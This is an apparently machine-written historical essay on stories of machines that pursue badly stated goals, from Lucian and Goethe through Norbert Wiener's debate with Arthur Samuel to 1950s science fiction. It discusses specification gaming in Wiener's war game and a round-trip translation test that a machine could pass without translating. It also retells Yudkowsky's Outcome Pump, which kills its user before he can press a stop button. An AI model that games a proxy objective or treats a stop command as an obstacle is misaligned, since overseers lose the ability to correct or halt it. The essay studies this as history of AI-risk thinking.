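# Stories of machines that pursue the wrong goal: their history in computing before 2000

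## What these stories have in common, and the older tales behind them

A runaway-optimizer parable is a story in which a machine competently pursues a badly stated goal and nobody stops it in time. People who worked with computers told such stories throughout the second half of the twentieth century, and later writers on the risks of artificial intelligence reused some of them. The best-known recent example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells in its history of the field. The plot is far older than computers, and writers on computing openly borrowed it from myths and fairy tales.

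In these stories, someone gives an instruction that leaves out something they care about, an agent carries it out well, and nobody can stop the agent before it does the damage. The *stated objective* is the goal as the person gave it, and the *intended goal* is what the person wanted. A gap between the two does little harm if the agent is clumsy or stops when told to.

### The formula, with numbers

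Let $X$ be the set of actions open to the machine. Write $V(x)$ for the score of an action $x$ on the stated objective and $U(x)$ for its worth to the person. The machine picks

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} V(x),$$

the action with the highest score. Harm follows when $U(x^*)$ is lower than the value of leaving things as they were. $V$ need not be a foolish measure. It may agree with $U$ about nearly every action the person had in mind and go wrong only at the very top of the ranking, which is where the machine is heading.

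*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The designers of a system that ranks posts and videos care about four things: advertising revenue $r$, the quality of engagement $q$, the diversity of content $d$ and the well-being of the community $w$. Overall value is the sum, $U = r + q + d + w$. Users have limited attention, so the four compete under the limit $r^2 + q^2 + d^2 + w^2 \leq 100$. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the machine to maximize only $V = r + q$. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 each and revenue and quality at 1 each, and the machine then steadily shifts attention toward the two things it was told to maximize.

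| Stage | $r$ | $q$ | $d$ | $w$ | Score $V$ | Value $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible $V$ | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the machine helps its owners. Value then falls and ends below where it began, while the score rises throughout. Switching the machine off partway would have given a value of 20, the highest the attention limit allows. The loss is therefore due as much to the lack of a stopping point as to the missing variables, and owners who watch only $V$ will see no reason to switch the machine off.

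$d$ and $w$ would also collapse to zero with other figures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine maximizes any continuous, strictly increasing score that covers only some of the attributes, and the process settles, every attribute left out of the score ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

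The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the table, their floor is zero and the loss is under two points. A second theorem covers lower floors. It assumes, roughly, that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while total value is maintained. Under that assumption, for any level of value, however low, there is a floor low enough that full optimization ends at or below that level.

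The AI researcher Stuart Russell had made the same point some years earlier in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He observed that when a system optimizes a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. He saw this as the moral of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and tales about genies: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The tales fit that description to varying degrees.

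### The apprentice, the king, the genie and the paw

The earliest known version of the sorcerer's apprentice is in *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, a second-century Greek dialogue by the satirist Lucian in which a sceptic listens to tall stories. The host, Eucrates, claims to have travelled with an Egyptian magician who could dress up a broom or a pestle, speak three syllables and make it do chores. Eucrates overhears the syllables. While the magician is at the market, he orders a pestle to carry water, and it does. He tells it to stop, but it keeps going until the house is full. He cuts it in two with an axe and then has two water-carriers. The magician returns, turns them back into wood and leaves him for good. Eucrates says he can still perform the trick but knows "only half the process".

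Goethe's ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797) replaces Lucian's pestle with a broom, which the apprentice uses to fill a bath. He doesn't say how much water he wants, and when the tub is full he discovers that he has forgotten the word that ends the spell. As in Lucian, he splits the broom with a hatchet, both halves carry water, and the master returns. In Walt Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice and falls asleep while the broom works.

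The apprentice's story has all three parts of the parable. He doesn't say how much water to fetch, the broom never tires, and a command would stop it, but he can't give it. He gets exactly what he wants until the tub is full.

Midas is a less certain case, because the ending depends on who tells it. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers Midas a reward, and he asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. He tries it on a twig, a stone and an apple, and is delighted until dinner, when the bread hardens in his hand and the wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. When he begs for mercy, Bacchus cancels the gift at once and sends him to wash in a river. Because the gift is stopped effectively, Ovid's version falls outside the class on a strict reading. Aristotle had earlier used Midas in the *Politics* as an example of a rich man who may die of hunger, and he mentions no rescue.

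Writers on AI mostly prefer the grim ending of the Midas story. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's telling, the king starves to death. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) has him turn his daughter to gold as well, though Ovid's scene has no daughter. In Ovid, Bacchus grants the wish "with grief" because he can see that it will do harm. He understands what would be good for Midas but follows the wording anyway, so the trouble is not always that the agent fails to understand.

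The genie fits worst, at least in the tale of the fisherman. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), cited this tale alongside the apprentice. In the text at World of Tales, the genie has spent centuries in a vase at the bottom of the sea. He vowed at first to make his rescuer rich, later to make him a king with three wishes a day, and at last, in anger at the long wait, to kill him. The fisherman has made no wish, so his danger does not come from wording one badly. Russell's sentence refers instead to the generic genie who grants wishes to the letter.

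W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902) is the borderline case. An old soldier gives the White family a dried paw that grants three wishes. Mr. White, who can think of nothing he lacks, asks for two hundred pounds to clear the debt on the house. His wife laughs at the risk, asking "how could two hundred pounds hurt you, father?" The next day a man from their son's employer tells them that machinery has killed their son. The firm admits no liability but offers two hundred pounds in compensation.

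In "The Monkey's Paw", the soldier explains that the holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow. The story therefore reads as a trap, because somebody wanted the harm. Without the holy man it would be a parable about indifference, and would seem the purest of these stories, since the wish omits a condition that nobody would think to state and the paw delivers the exact sum. But Mr. White's wish could have been granted in many ways, such as the bag of cash in the bed that his son jokes about. If the paw's only goal were to produce the two hundred pounds, it would have had no reason to choose a death over a forgotten legacy, unless the death happened to be the easiest way.

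### Revolt, breakdown and misuse

The definition excludes most of the famous stories about dangerous machines. In a *revolt story*, machines turn on people from motives of their own. The standard example is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English. Taylor and Dorin (2018) summarize the plot in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey of early writing about self-reproducing machines. A factory makes artificial workers without feelings. One of its scientists experiments with giving them pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and rise against them. The humans, besieged in the factory, can bargain only with the secret formula, without which the robots will die out.

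The scientist made a mistake whose results he did not foresee, and in that respect the play resembles the parable. But rewording the robots' orders would not have saved anyone, because the robots had stopped taking orders. A rough test for doubtful cases is therefore whether a better instruction, or a working way to stop the machine, would have prevented the harm.

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) also fails the test, for a different reason. Nobody sets the evolution of its machines a goal, good or bad. As Taylor and Dorin recount, the machines evolve because people find it profitable to breed better ones, and they end up living on their makers as parasites. There is no uprising. Burden and colleagues place Butler's earlier newspaper letter, "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863), next to *Frankenstein* as an expression of the fear that our creations will turn against us. "Turn against"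 is strong for what Butler describes. His letter supposed that machines would one day keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly.

In a breakdown story, the machine is not competent enough. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) shows a population living underground in the care of a single Machine, which has a "mending apparatus" to repair its faults. When the apparatus falls into disrepair, that world ends, and people die because the Machine no longer does what they want.

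Deliberate misuse differs from these stories because the person wants the harm, so the stated objective matches the intended goal. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued that such distinctions are beside the point. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, he imagines cheap 3-D-printed assassination drones and says it makes almost no difference whether terrorists or an AI system send them out, because the danger lies in the device that can kill. That is a good argument for anyone deciding which devices to allow, but it is less helpful for working out what went wrong, because wording an objective carefully does not stop someone who intends the harm.

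### Literal execution and optimization

*Literal execution* means carrying out an instruction exactly as written, without searching for better ways to satisfy it. *Optimization* means searching among possible actions for the one that scores highest on the stated objective. The formula above describes optimization, but the broom and Midas's touch are examples of literal execution. The broom repeats one procedure, and Midas's touch applies one rule to everything he handles, including bread.

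An article on the King Midas problem from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gives an example of the other kind, in which the machine finds its own way to reach the goal. The owner of a domestic robot asks it for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks the owner's cat. A machine that only followed a recipe would have stopped when it found the refrigerator empty, but this one kept looking for something to cook.

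As the two kinds of machine become more capable, their failures get worse in different ways. If the broom works twice as fast, the house floods in half the time, but anyone could still have predicted the flood from the instruction. Giving an optimizer more abilities enlarges the set $X$, so the best available $V$ can only rise or stay the same. But $U$ may fall, and the option the optimizer now chooses may lie in a part of $X$ that the person never considered.

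The stories also differ in what happens when someone tries to stop the machine. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a future comes up that scores well. Its makers have fitted an Emergency Regret Button and given a huge negative score to any future in which the user presses it, hoping to steer the device away from upsetting people. When a wish goes wrong, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls from the sky and kills him before he can press it, because a future in which he dies without pressing the button avoids the penalty and scores very well.

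This is an extreme case, since no real machine chooses among all physically possible futures. But nothing like it could happen to the apprentice, because the broom never keeps him from saying the magic word. He has forgotten it, and the trouble ends when his master speaks. A working stop command is enough when a machine only carries out instructions literally, but an optimizer may treat the command as an obstacle to a high score.

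### Borrowing and resemblance

Many of these plots are so alike that it is easy to see borrowing where there was none. A *documented link* is evidence that one author took a story from another, such as a citation, a reprint or a recorded conversation. Similarity without such evidence counts only as a resemblance, however striking it is.

Paul Dukas subtitled his orchestral piece *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1897) a scherzo "after a ballad by Goethe", so his source is clear. Taylor and Dorin report that Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work in 1951. George Eliot's source is harder to establish. A chapter of her last book (1879) discusses machines that reproduce and evolve, and Butler believed she had "cribbed" it from *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think the truth is more complicated. Eliot's narrator, asked where the ideas came from, replies that they seem to be flying about in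 the air "with other germs", and ideas did sometimes spread that way, without a single identifiable source.

Goethe's ballad looks certain to derive from Lucian's dialogue, because both have an animated household tool, water, an axe and two carriers. The editor of an online edition of Lucian calls the dialogue the inspiration for the ballad but offers no evidence. Folktales make the origin of such stories harder to trace. In an English fairy tale, "The Master and His Pupil", a boy accidentally summons a demon and tells it to water a flower, and it pours until the room begins to fill. A writer who has a machine flood a house could have taken the idea from any of these stories, or from everyday experience such as a bath overflowing.

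Even a clear reference to an older tale may not show that a writer borrowed from it. When Mrs. White hears about the paw, she remarks that it "Sounds like the *Arabian Nights*", so Jacobs plainly had the collection in mind, but the remark does not show that he took his plot from any tale in it. Similarly, Russell's 2014 comment shows that he knew the stories of the genie, the apprentice and Midas and saw his own point in them, but it is no evidence that he learned the point about unconstrained variables from them.

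## Norbert Wiener's warnings and Arthur Samuel's reply, 1948–1964

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared computers with the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw by name, so his debt to the tales is documented. During the Second World War he had worked on predicting the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. From 1948 until his death in 1964 he warned that automatic machines could do harm, and increasingly that they could do it by following their instructions. His best evidence was a program that played checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the program, replied in print that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

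### From the chess machine to the monkey's paw

Wiener first worried about the concentration of power. In a passage of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) that later appeared separately as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he described the fast computer as a central nervous system for automatic control. Photoelectric cells and thermometers would supply it with readings, motors would act on its results, and gauges would report back what the motors had done. He also thought a chess-playing machine might be "as good a player as the vast majority of the human race", a remark that MIT Libraries (2011) quotes in a note on the first edition. He hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh what the new science was adding to the concentration of power, but he called this "a very slight hope", in a passage that Steve Heims quotes in his introduction to *The Human Use of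 Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950).

The badly stated goal appeared in Wiener's writing a year after *Cybernetics*, in *The Machine Age* (1949), an essay the *New York Times* had invited him to write on "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be". Markoff (2013) recounts in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* that the Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the first draft and asked for a second. Markel's department then wanted the first draft back so that it could combine the two, but Wiener was travelling in Mexico by then and gave up. The essay ended up in MIT's archives, where an independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, found it in December 2012.

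In the excerpts that Markoff published, Wiener predicts that machines will do what people ask of them and "not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrates this gap between the stated objective and the intended goal with W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". He then turns to machines that learn from experience, and warns that each bit of independence people give them is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He compares these machines to a genie and writes that nobody has reason to expect it to be well disposed. Wiener never quite separated this danger, that a machine might defy its owners, from the danger of a machine that does exactly what it is told.

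The essay went unread for more than sixty years, so no writer of that period can have taken the idea from it, though they could have found it in Wiener's published books. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over technology, also attributes two examples to the 1949 essay, a factory that bankrupts its owner and a war won on points. Markoff's excerpts contain neither, and the newsletter's quotation about the war matches a sentence from 1960 almost word for word, so both examples probably date from 1960.

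Wiener's best-known early treatment of the subject is in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he revised in 1954. The book discusses a review of *Cybernetics* that Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, published in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Dubarle had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would gather data on markets and public opinion and work out the state's best move, as if politics were a game. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity. His concern was deliberate misuse rather than a badly stated goal. He feared that some people would use the machine to control the rest, or that politicians would come to govern as mechanically as if they were machines themselves.

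A few pages later he complains that Americans have plenty of know-how and very little "know-what", by which he means deciding what their purposes are to be. He tells of an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and turned out to care nothing for the music, only for the mechanism. People like this, he thought, would accept a machine's decisions without asking what principles lay behind them, and would end up like the father in Jacobs's story. (In this version the father wishes for a hundred pounds. Wiener has the correct sum, two hundred, in his later retellings, so he may have been working from memory.)

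He then sorts decision-making machines into two types. A machine that cannot learn is of the Monkey's Paw type, "completely literal-minded", and its owners should examine its rules before relying on it. A machine that learns is of the Bottled Djinnee type, and it need not decide as its owners would have. He uses chess to show how this might happen. Designers can build the rules of legal play into a learning machine as constraints, which it cannot alter, or as preferences, which it can. If the rules are only preferences, the machine may change "without notice" into one that does a quite different task.

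In 1954, Wiener saw literalness as a fault of machines that could not learn. The runaway-optimizer parable requires a machine that is both literal about the goal and inventive about the means, but Wiener had attributed these qualities to different kinds of machine. Samuel's checkers program helped him combine them.

### The program that beat its author

Wiener set out the argument at length on 27 December 1959, in a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. *Science* printed a version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener argued that a machine can go beyond what its designers are capable of in some respects, which makes it more useful but also more dangerous. He rejected the common claim that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, along with the conclusion people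 drew from it, that anyone can step in at any time and change what the machine does.

His evidence was that learning programs could beat the people who wrote them. Suppose a checkers program scores each legal move by three things: how many squares it commands ($c$), how freely its pieces can move ($m$) and how many pieces it has ($n$). The score is a weighted sum,

$$s = w_1 c + w_2 m + w_3 n,$$

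and the program plays the move with the highest $s$. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (Wiener, 1964), Wiener mentions weights in the ratio 10:3:2 or 9:4:4 as two possible choices. With two invented moves, the difference matters:

| Move | $c$ | $m$ | $n$ | Score at 10:3:2 | Score at 9:4:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 21 |

The program plays A with the first set of weights and B with the second. A program that never changes its weights has what Wiener calls a rigid personality, and an opponent who finds one trick that works can keep using it. A learning program stops playing from time to time to review its past games. Wiener explained in the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics* that it tries to use quantities like $c$, $m$ and $n$ to build a function that equals 1 for games it won and 0 for games it lost. It then resumes play with the new weights.

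According to Wiener, such programs could clearly outplay their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of this. They still played the endgame clumsily because they used the same strategy at every stage, and a board with few pieces calls for a different one. He concluded that the programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of whoever made them. This is an overstatement, since Samuel could turn off the computer whenever he liked, even when he was losing. But his losses do show that he could not foresee the program's moves, since otherwise he would have had an answer to them, and the rest of Wiener's argument depends only on that.

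Learning changed the weights in Samuel's program but not its definition of a win. However original its play became, the program still pursued the one aim Samuel had written into it.

### Too fast to correct

Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build, but he warned that they may understand it too late. If a machine finishes its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He gave the example of a driver who reacts too slowly to keep the car from hitting a wall. People can correct a machine only if they can notice a problem, understand it and act on it before the machine does the damage.

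A working switch is therefore not enough. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who falls because his body does not tell him what position he is in. The sorcerer's apprentice had a similar problem. If he had needed to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before he found it.

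Wiener's industrial example is much slower. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. By then he has an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, and it bankrupts him. A faster factory would make the same delay more damaging. Wiener gives no figures, but suppose the factory makes 50,000 bottles a week and can sell 40,000. After 26 weeks, 260,000 bottles are unsold. If the factory doubles its output and sales stay the same, the weekly surplus rises to 60,000, and the same delay leaves 1.56 million unsold.

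The parable is modest. The factory does not resist anyone, and it need not be clever. Wiener's phrase "on the basis of maximum productivity" fits both a plain production line running at full speed, which would be literal execution, and a program that searches for ways to raise output, which would be optimization. A real owner might well notice six months of unsold stock in his warehouse. But the example isolates the error well. The objective was sensible as long as the owner could sell what he made, but it included no instruction about when to stop.

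### A victory on points

The war game is the stronger example because its machine actually searches for a way to win. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because they would probably wipe out humanity before it had enough experience, and the weapons would change in the meantime. It would have to practise on a war game, as staff officers do, with rules that define victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

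A game might award ten points for every enemy base destroyed and deduct nothing for a city lost at home. In the notation of the previous section, the points are the score $V$ and the country's real interests are $U$. A cautious plan destroys six bases, loses no cities and scores 60. A reckless one destroys eight, loses every city and scores 80. The machine picks the reckless plan, although nobody told it to sacrifice the cities. A programmer who had practised only cautious plans might never notice that the rules allowed this. More practice by the machine would not help either, because it would make the machine better at collecting points.

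Wiener then turned to the tales, which he said all assume that magic is "literal-minded", and drew from them the warning for which people now remember the article. If people use a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, "the purpose put into the machine" had better be the one they actually want, not a colourful imitation of it. A rough objective may do if the owners can watch the machine and stop it in time, because they can correct it as they go, but the objective has to be more exact the less they can interfere.

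Not everything in the article supports this argument. Wiener also says that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient but cannot have both completely, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. As machines improve, he adds, the dominance of machines that Samuel Butler foresaw comes "nearer and nearer". This passage is close to a revolt story, since it suggests that a better machine obeys less, whereas the war-game machine is dangerous because it obeys perfectly.

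### "A machine is not a genie"

Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints an extract in which he says that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. (According to Pessimists Archive, he added "Wiener to the contrary" to this last claim.) He says that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. The machine can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. Anyone who disagrees, he says, must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

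This is hard to fault as a description of a computer in 1960, but it does not answer the war game, in which the machine does not need to want anything. Someone writes scoring rules and leaves out the survival of the country. The machine then finds a winning plan that the programmers had not thought of and have no time to examine. In Samuel's terms, winning on points is an intention specified in advance, and the sacrifice of the cities is a subsidiary intention derived from it. His account accurately describes how the disaster would happen, although he treats it as a reason not to worry.

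The word "intentions" is ambiguous. A programmer's intentions as specified in advance are the stated objective, which may differ from what the programmer intended in the ordinary sense, and Wiener's argument is about that difference. Similarly, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true if it means that the output follows from the program and the data, but false if it means that the programmer knew what the output would be. Wiener made this distinction in *God and Golem, Inc.*, without mentioning Samuel's article. He allowed that the designer had in one sense built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all its new habits. He pointed out that Samuel should have had no difficulty beating his own program if he had foreseen them.

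Wiener was more careful on that point in 1964 than he had been in 1960. He reported that the program had beaten Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period, but that Samuel, who by his own account was no checkers expert to begin with, had learned to win again after some instruction and practice. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, instead reports that the program "now consistently beats him". The two accounts may describe different versions of the program or different months, but they agree that it consistently beat Samuel for a time.

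Samuel has a better case against the rest of what Wiener wrote. Wiener's examples of clever slaves dominating their masters and Butler's conquering machines suggest something with purposes of its own, so Samuel's reply that a machine "does not possess a will" is relevant to them. Samuel was also right to insist that responsibility stays with the programmer, though Wiener agreed. In 1954 Wiener had warned that a man who throws his responsibility onto a machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

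Burck describes Samuel's fuller position by 1964. Samuel expected that programs would in time modify their own rules, modify how they modified them, and design more powerful machines. But people would first have to show them how, which would take a still greater understanding, so people would necessarily stay in control. The one exception he acknowledged was a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. He thought anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

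This argument bears on Wiener's because, if control grows along with understanding, anyone able to build a dangerous machine will also be able to manage it. But it conflates understanding a method of learning with understanding what a machine has learned by it. Samuel invented the method and understood it completely, yet he still lost games to the program. His explanation for losing also supports Wiener's case. He said the program won because it could complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years, not because it knew anything beyond human reach. His figures illustrate Wiener's 1960 point that machines might be understandable in principle and still finish long before anyone had understood them.

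### Who writes the rules

*God and Golem, Inc.* grew out of lectures that Wiener gave in 1962, and he finished its preface in August 1963. In 1954 he had treated literal-minded machines and learning machines as two types, but here he writes that automation "in which the devices learn" will probably be as literal-minded as magic, which grants what people ask for and not what they should have asked for. A machine set to win a game will pursue only winning by the rules. In a war game, it will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmers have included survival in the definition of victory.

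Wiener also explains why they might leave it out. In 1960 the omission had looked like an oversight. Now he observes that nobody is an expert on nuclear war, since nobody has fought one in which both sides had the weapons, so estimates of the damage are conjecture. He says that those who conjecture the least damage appear patriotic, and that generals and admirals have jobs to protect and missile companies a market. When such people define victory for a machine, he says, many of them will "ask for the £200" and forget to mention that the son should survive. The passage is bitter, and it is better evidence of his opinion of the armed forces than of their war games. He suspects that the United States or Russia is toying with such machines, but writes only that he knows nothing to contradict that assumption. Still, the motives he describes would make the omission harder to correct than an oversight,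 because a programmer who has a reason to leave something out may not welcome a correction.

Wiener's remedy is to keep people in the feedback loop. He says we usually get what we want by comparing our progress with what we expected and changing course if they differ, so that "the feedback goes through us". If designers build all the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they have to foresee every step at the start. He would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree.

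Wiener was sceptical of the failsafe devices then in fashion. An engineer who knows that a pump may break down can design it to empty itself instead of exploding. But this works only for a danger that someone has already recognized, and the danger of a badly chosen goal lies in consequences its author did not consider.

For ordinary uses he recommended mixed systems, in which a person judges the machine's work while it is still in progress. A medical machine should help the doctor pick out the relevant signs and leave the diagnosis to him. A translating machine should offer several versions of a sentence to an expert, who chooses among them. Wiener considered whether a mechanical test could replace the expert. One machine could translate an English text into Danish and a second could translate it back, and the result would have to be recognizably equivalent to the original. He called this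 test necessary "if not sufficient", and a learning machine might exploit it. Two machines that passed the English text along unchanged would get a perfect score without producing any Danish. Wiener does not give this example, but it resembles his war game, because in both cases a measurable test stands in for what people want and a machine can pass the test without giving them any of it.

As Wiener had already described, the mixed system works only if a person can keep up with the machine. A translator has time to compare three versions of a sentence, but an officer facing a missile attack may have none, and the outcome then depends entirely on how the objective was worded.

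### What other people were worried about

Few of Wiener's contemporaries discussed the wording of machines' objectives. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation surveyed the arguments about machine intelligence in "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" (in the anthology *Computers and Thought*, 1963). He dealt mainly with whether machines could be intelligent, proposed treating intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions, and hoped to make sceptics more tolerant of the research. His arguments about intelligence did not settle whether an intelligent machine would do what its owner wanted.

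The public seems to have taken Wiener's article as a story about machines in revolt. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, places the article among that decade's fears of automation and nuclear annihilation. Hong also quotes a comic poem of 1961 by Felicia Lamport, which ends with a pun on Wiener's name. In the poem, "Thinking machines are outwitting their masters" and openly defy science, unlike the machine in Wiener's war game, which follows its rules exactly. Wiener was partly responsible for this reading, because he began and ended his discussion of machines in the article's first half with Butler.

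Burck sorted the fears of 1964 into three kinds. People feared that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to humiliate people, and that people would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. The third fear is the closest to Wiener's. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck's readers that a computer is single-minded, while a person serves many motives at once even when concentrating on one thing. Single-mindedness does no harm in technical work, where success is simple to define, but it matters a great deal in social, military or moral decisions, where we expect a human official to do the right thing in circumstances that nobody foresaw. In *Science*, David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler gave the example of a computer that plots a highway's route from physical factors alone, when nobody has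 told it to avoid making the landscape ugly. They also worried, as Wiener did, that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge.

Burck found these warnings one-sided. He wrote that they came from supposition, not experience, and assumed that people would take the worst possible course. He argued that computers force their users to formulate problems more thoroughly than before, which makes it hard to overlook what a program leaves out. Most computers also belonged to businesses, he added, and a company that surrendered its judgment to a machine would lose to smarter competitors.

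Burck's point about competition is a good reply to the bottle factory example, because when one owner goes bankrupt, the others hear about it and add a line about inventory to their programs. But in the war game example, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. Burck is also right that programming forces people to think harder about what they want, and Wiener said much the same, but this helps only with omissions that the programmer thinks of while writing the program.

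### Samuel in 1981

Samuel returned to the subject long after Wiener's death. *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), a short set of comments in a computer file dated 3 March 1981, discusses a paper Wiener wrote in 1952. The file bears the name of Pesi Masani, who edited Wiener's collected works, so Samuel presumably wrote the comments for that edition. He praises the paper as level-headed and contrasts it with Wiener's later ones, naming the 1960 article. Samuel writes that Wiener developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in his last years, and that it was an irony of fate that he did not live to see his fears turn out "largely unjustified".

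Samuel thought Wiener had been complacent in 1952, and he supports this partly by quoting a sentence from that year's paper, in which Wiener attributes the dangers of machines to "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than to an independent will. But that sentence would also serve as a summary of the war game. By 1960 Wiener thought such stupidities could do more damage, because he had seen machines learn and had come to expect them to be fast. His view of where the danger comes from had changed much less than Samuel's contrast between the early and late papers suggests.

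Samuel's criticism of Wiener as a forecaster was stronger. In 1952 Wiener believed that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain, and that they could not store and process information, which became their main use. Having underestimated computers so badly, he could also have overestimated them. By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and had caused no catastrophe of the kind Wiener described, which counts against anyone who had thought one was close.

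It counts for less against Wiener's warning, which applied only to machines that pursue a goal too quickly for people to interfere. There were few chances to test that warning in the two decades after his article. Samuel himself remarked that the automatic factory Wiener had envisioned was "still not fully realized".

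## Science fiction about machines that obey too well, 1942–1965

By 1960, when Wiener and Samuel argued in *Science*, American science fiction magazines had been printing stories about over-obedient machines for eighteen years. Two years later Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, surveyed the genre in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (1962), published in the December issue of the computer trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. She grouped some of the stories under the heading "Literal Fulfilment". Her bibliography lists 28 works of fiction, most of them from the 1950s.

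### What Ascher found

In the stories under "Literal Fulfilment," people must word their instructions carefully because computers take them literally. Ascher gives two examples. In Anton Lee Baker's "They've Been Working on . . ." (1958), a computer system does all the routing and scheduling for a railroad, and the omission of one seemingly minor detail from its program causes confusion. In Walter M. Miller's "Dumb Waiter" (1952), a system that runs most of a city's routine services gets in the way when people who fled a war try to come home three years later.

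She finds the same fault in Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day" (1956), in which a computer tests everyone who wants to be president for honesty, intelligence and a desire for peace, and selects the best qualified. Nobody can tamper with it from the inside, but it applies its criteria literally. A group of men who know exactly how it works can therefore fool it by optimizing for those criteria, so they decide who wins.

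In a later story of this kind, Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), a man refuses to pay a book club for a book he did not order, Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped*. His case passes from one computer to the next, each treating the record it receives as correct, until a court condemns him to death for kidnapping and murdering Stevenson. The governor pardons him, but the pardon goes astray because it lacks the proper routing. None of the computers searches for a better way of doing anything. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Computers* calls this a "straightforward foul-up" story, a label that would also fit Baker's railroad.

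Ascher also reports that the domination of people by machines "no longer seems to be a major theme". Most of her examples are old. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1893), a chess-playing machine loses a game and strangles its maker, and in Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), a conscious metal brain builds giants to conquer the world. She attributes the change to the fact that computers in fiction usually cannot move about, and that the robots that can move had become obedient. To explain their obedience, she quotes the anthologist Groff Conklin, who credited Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, formulated in the early 1940s.

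She got this result partly because she left robots out of her sample. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also says that artificial brains in the early pulp magazines tended to go mad and turn on their creators, but it says revolutions against a ruling machine have "long" been commonplace and cites novels from 1951 and 1960. Two other dangerous computers, Colossus and HAL, reached the public within six years of the survey. Her sample does show that writers in the 1950s no longer had to make a computer hate people for it to cause trouble.

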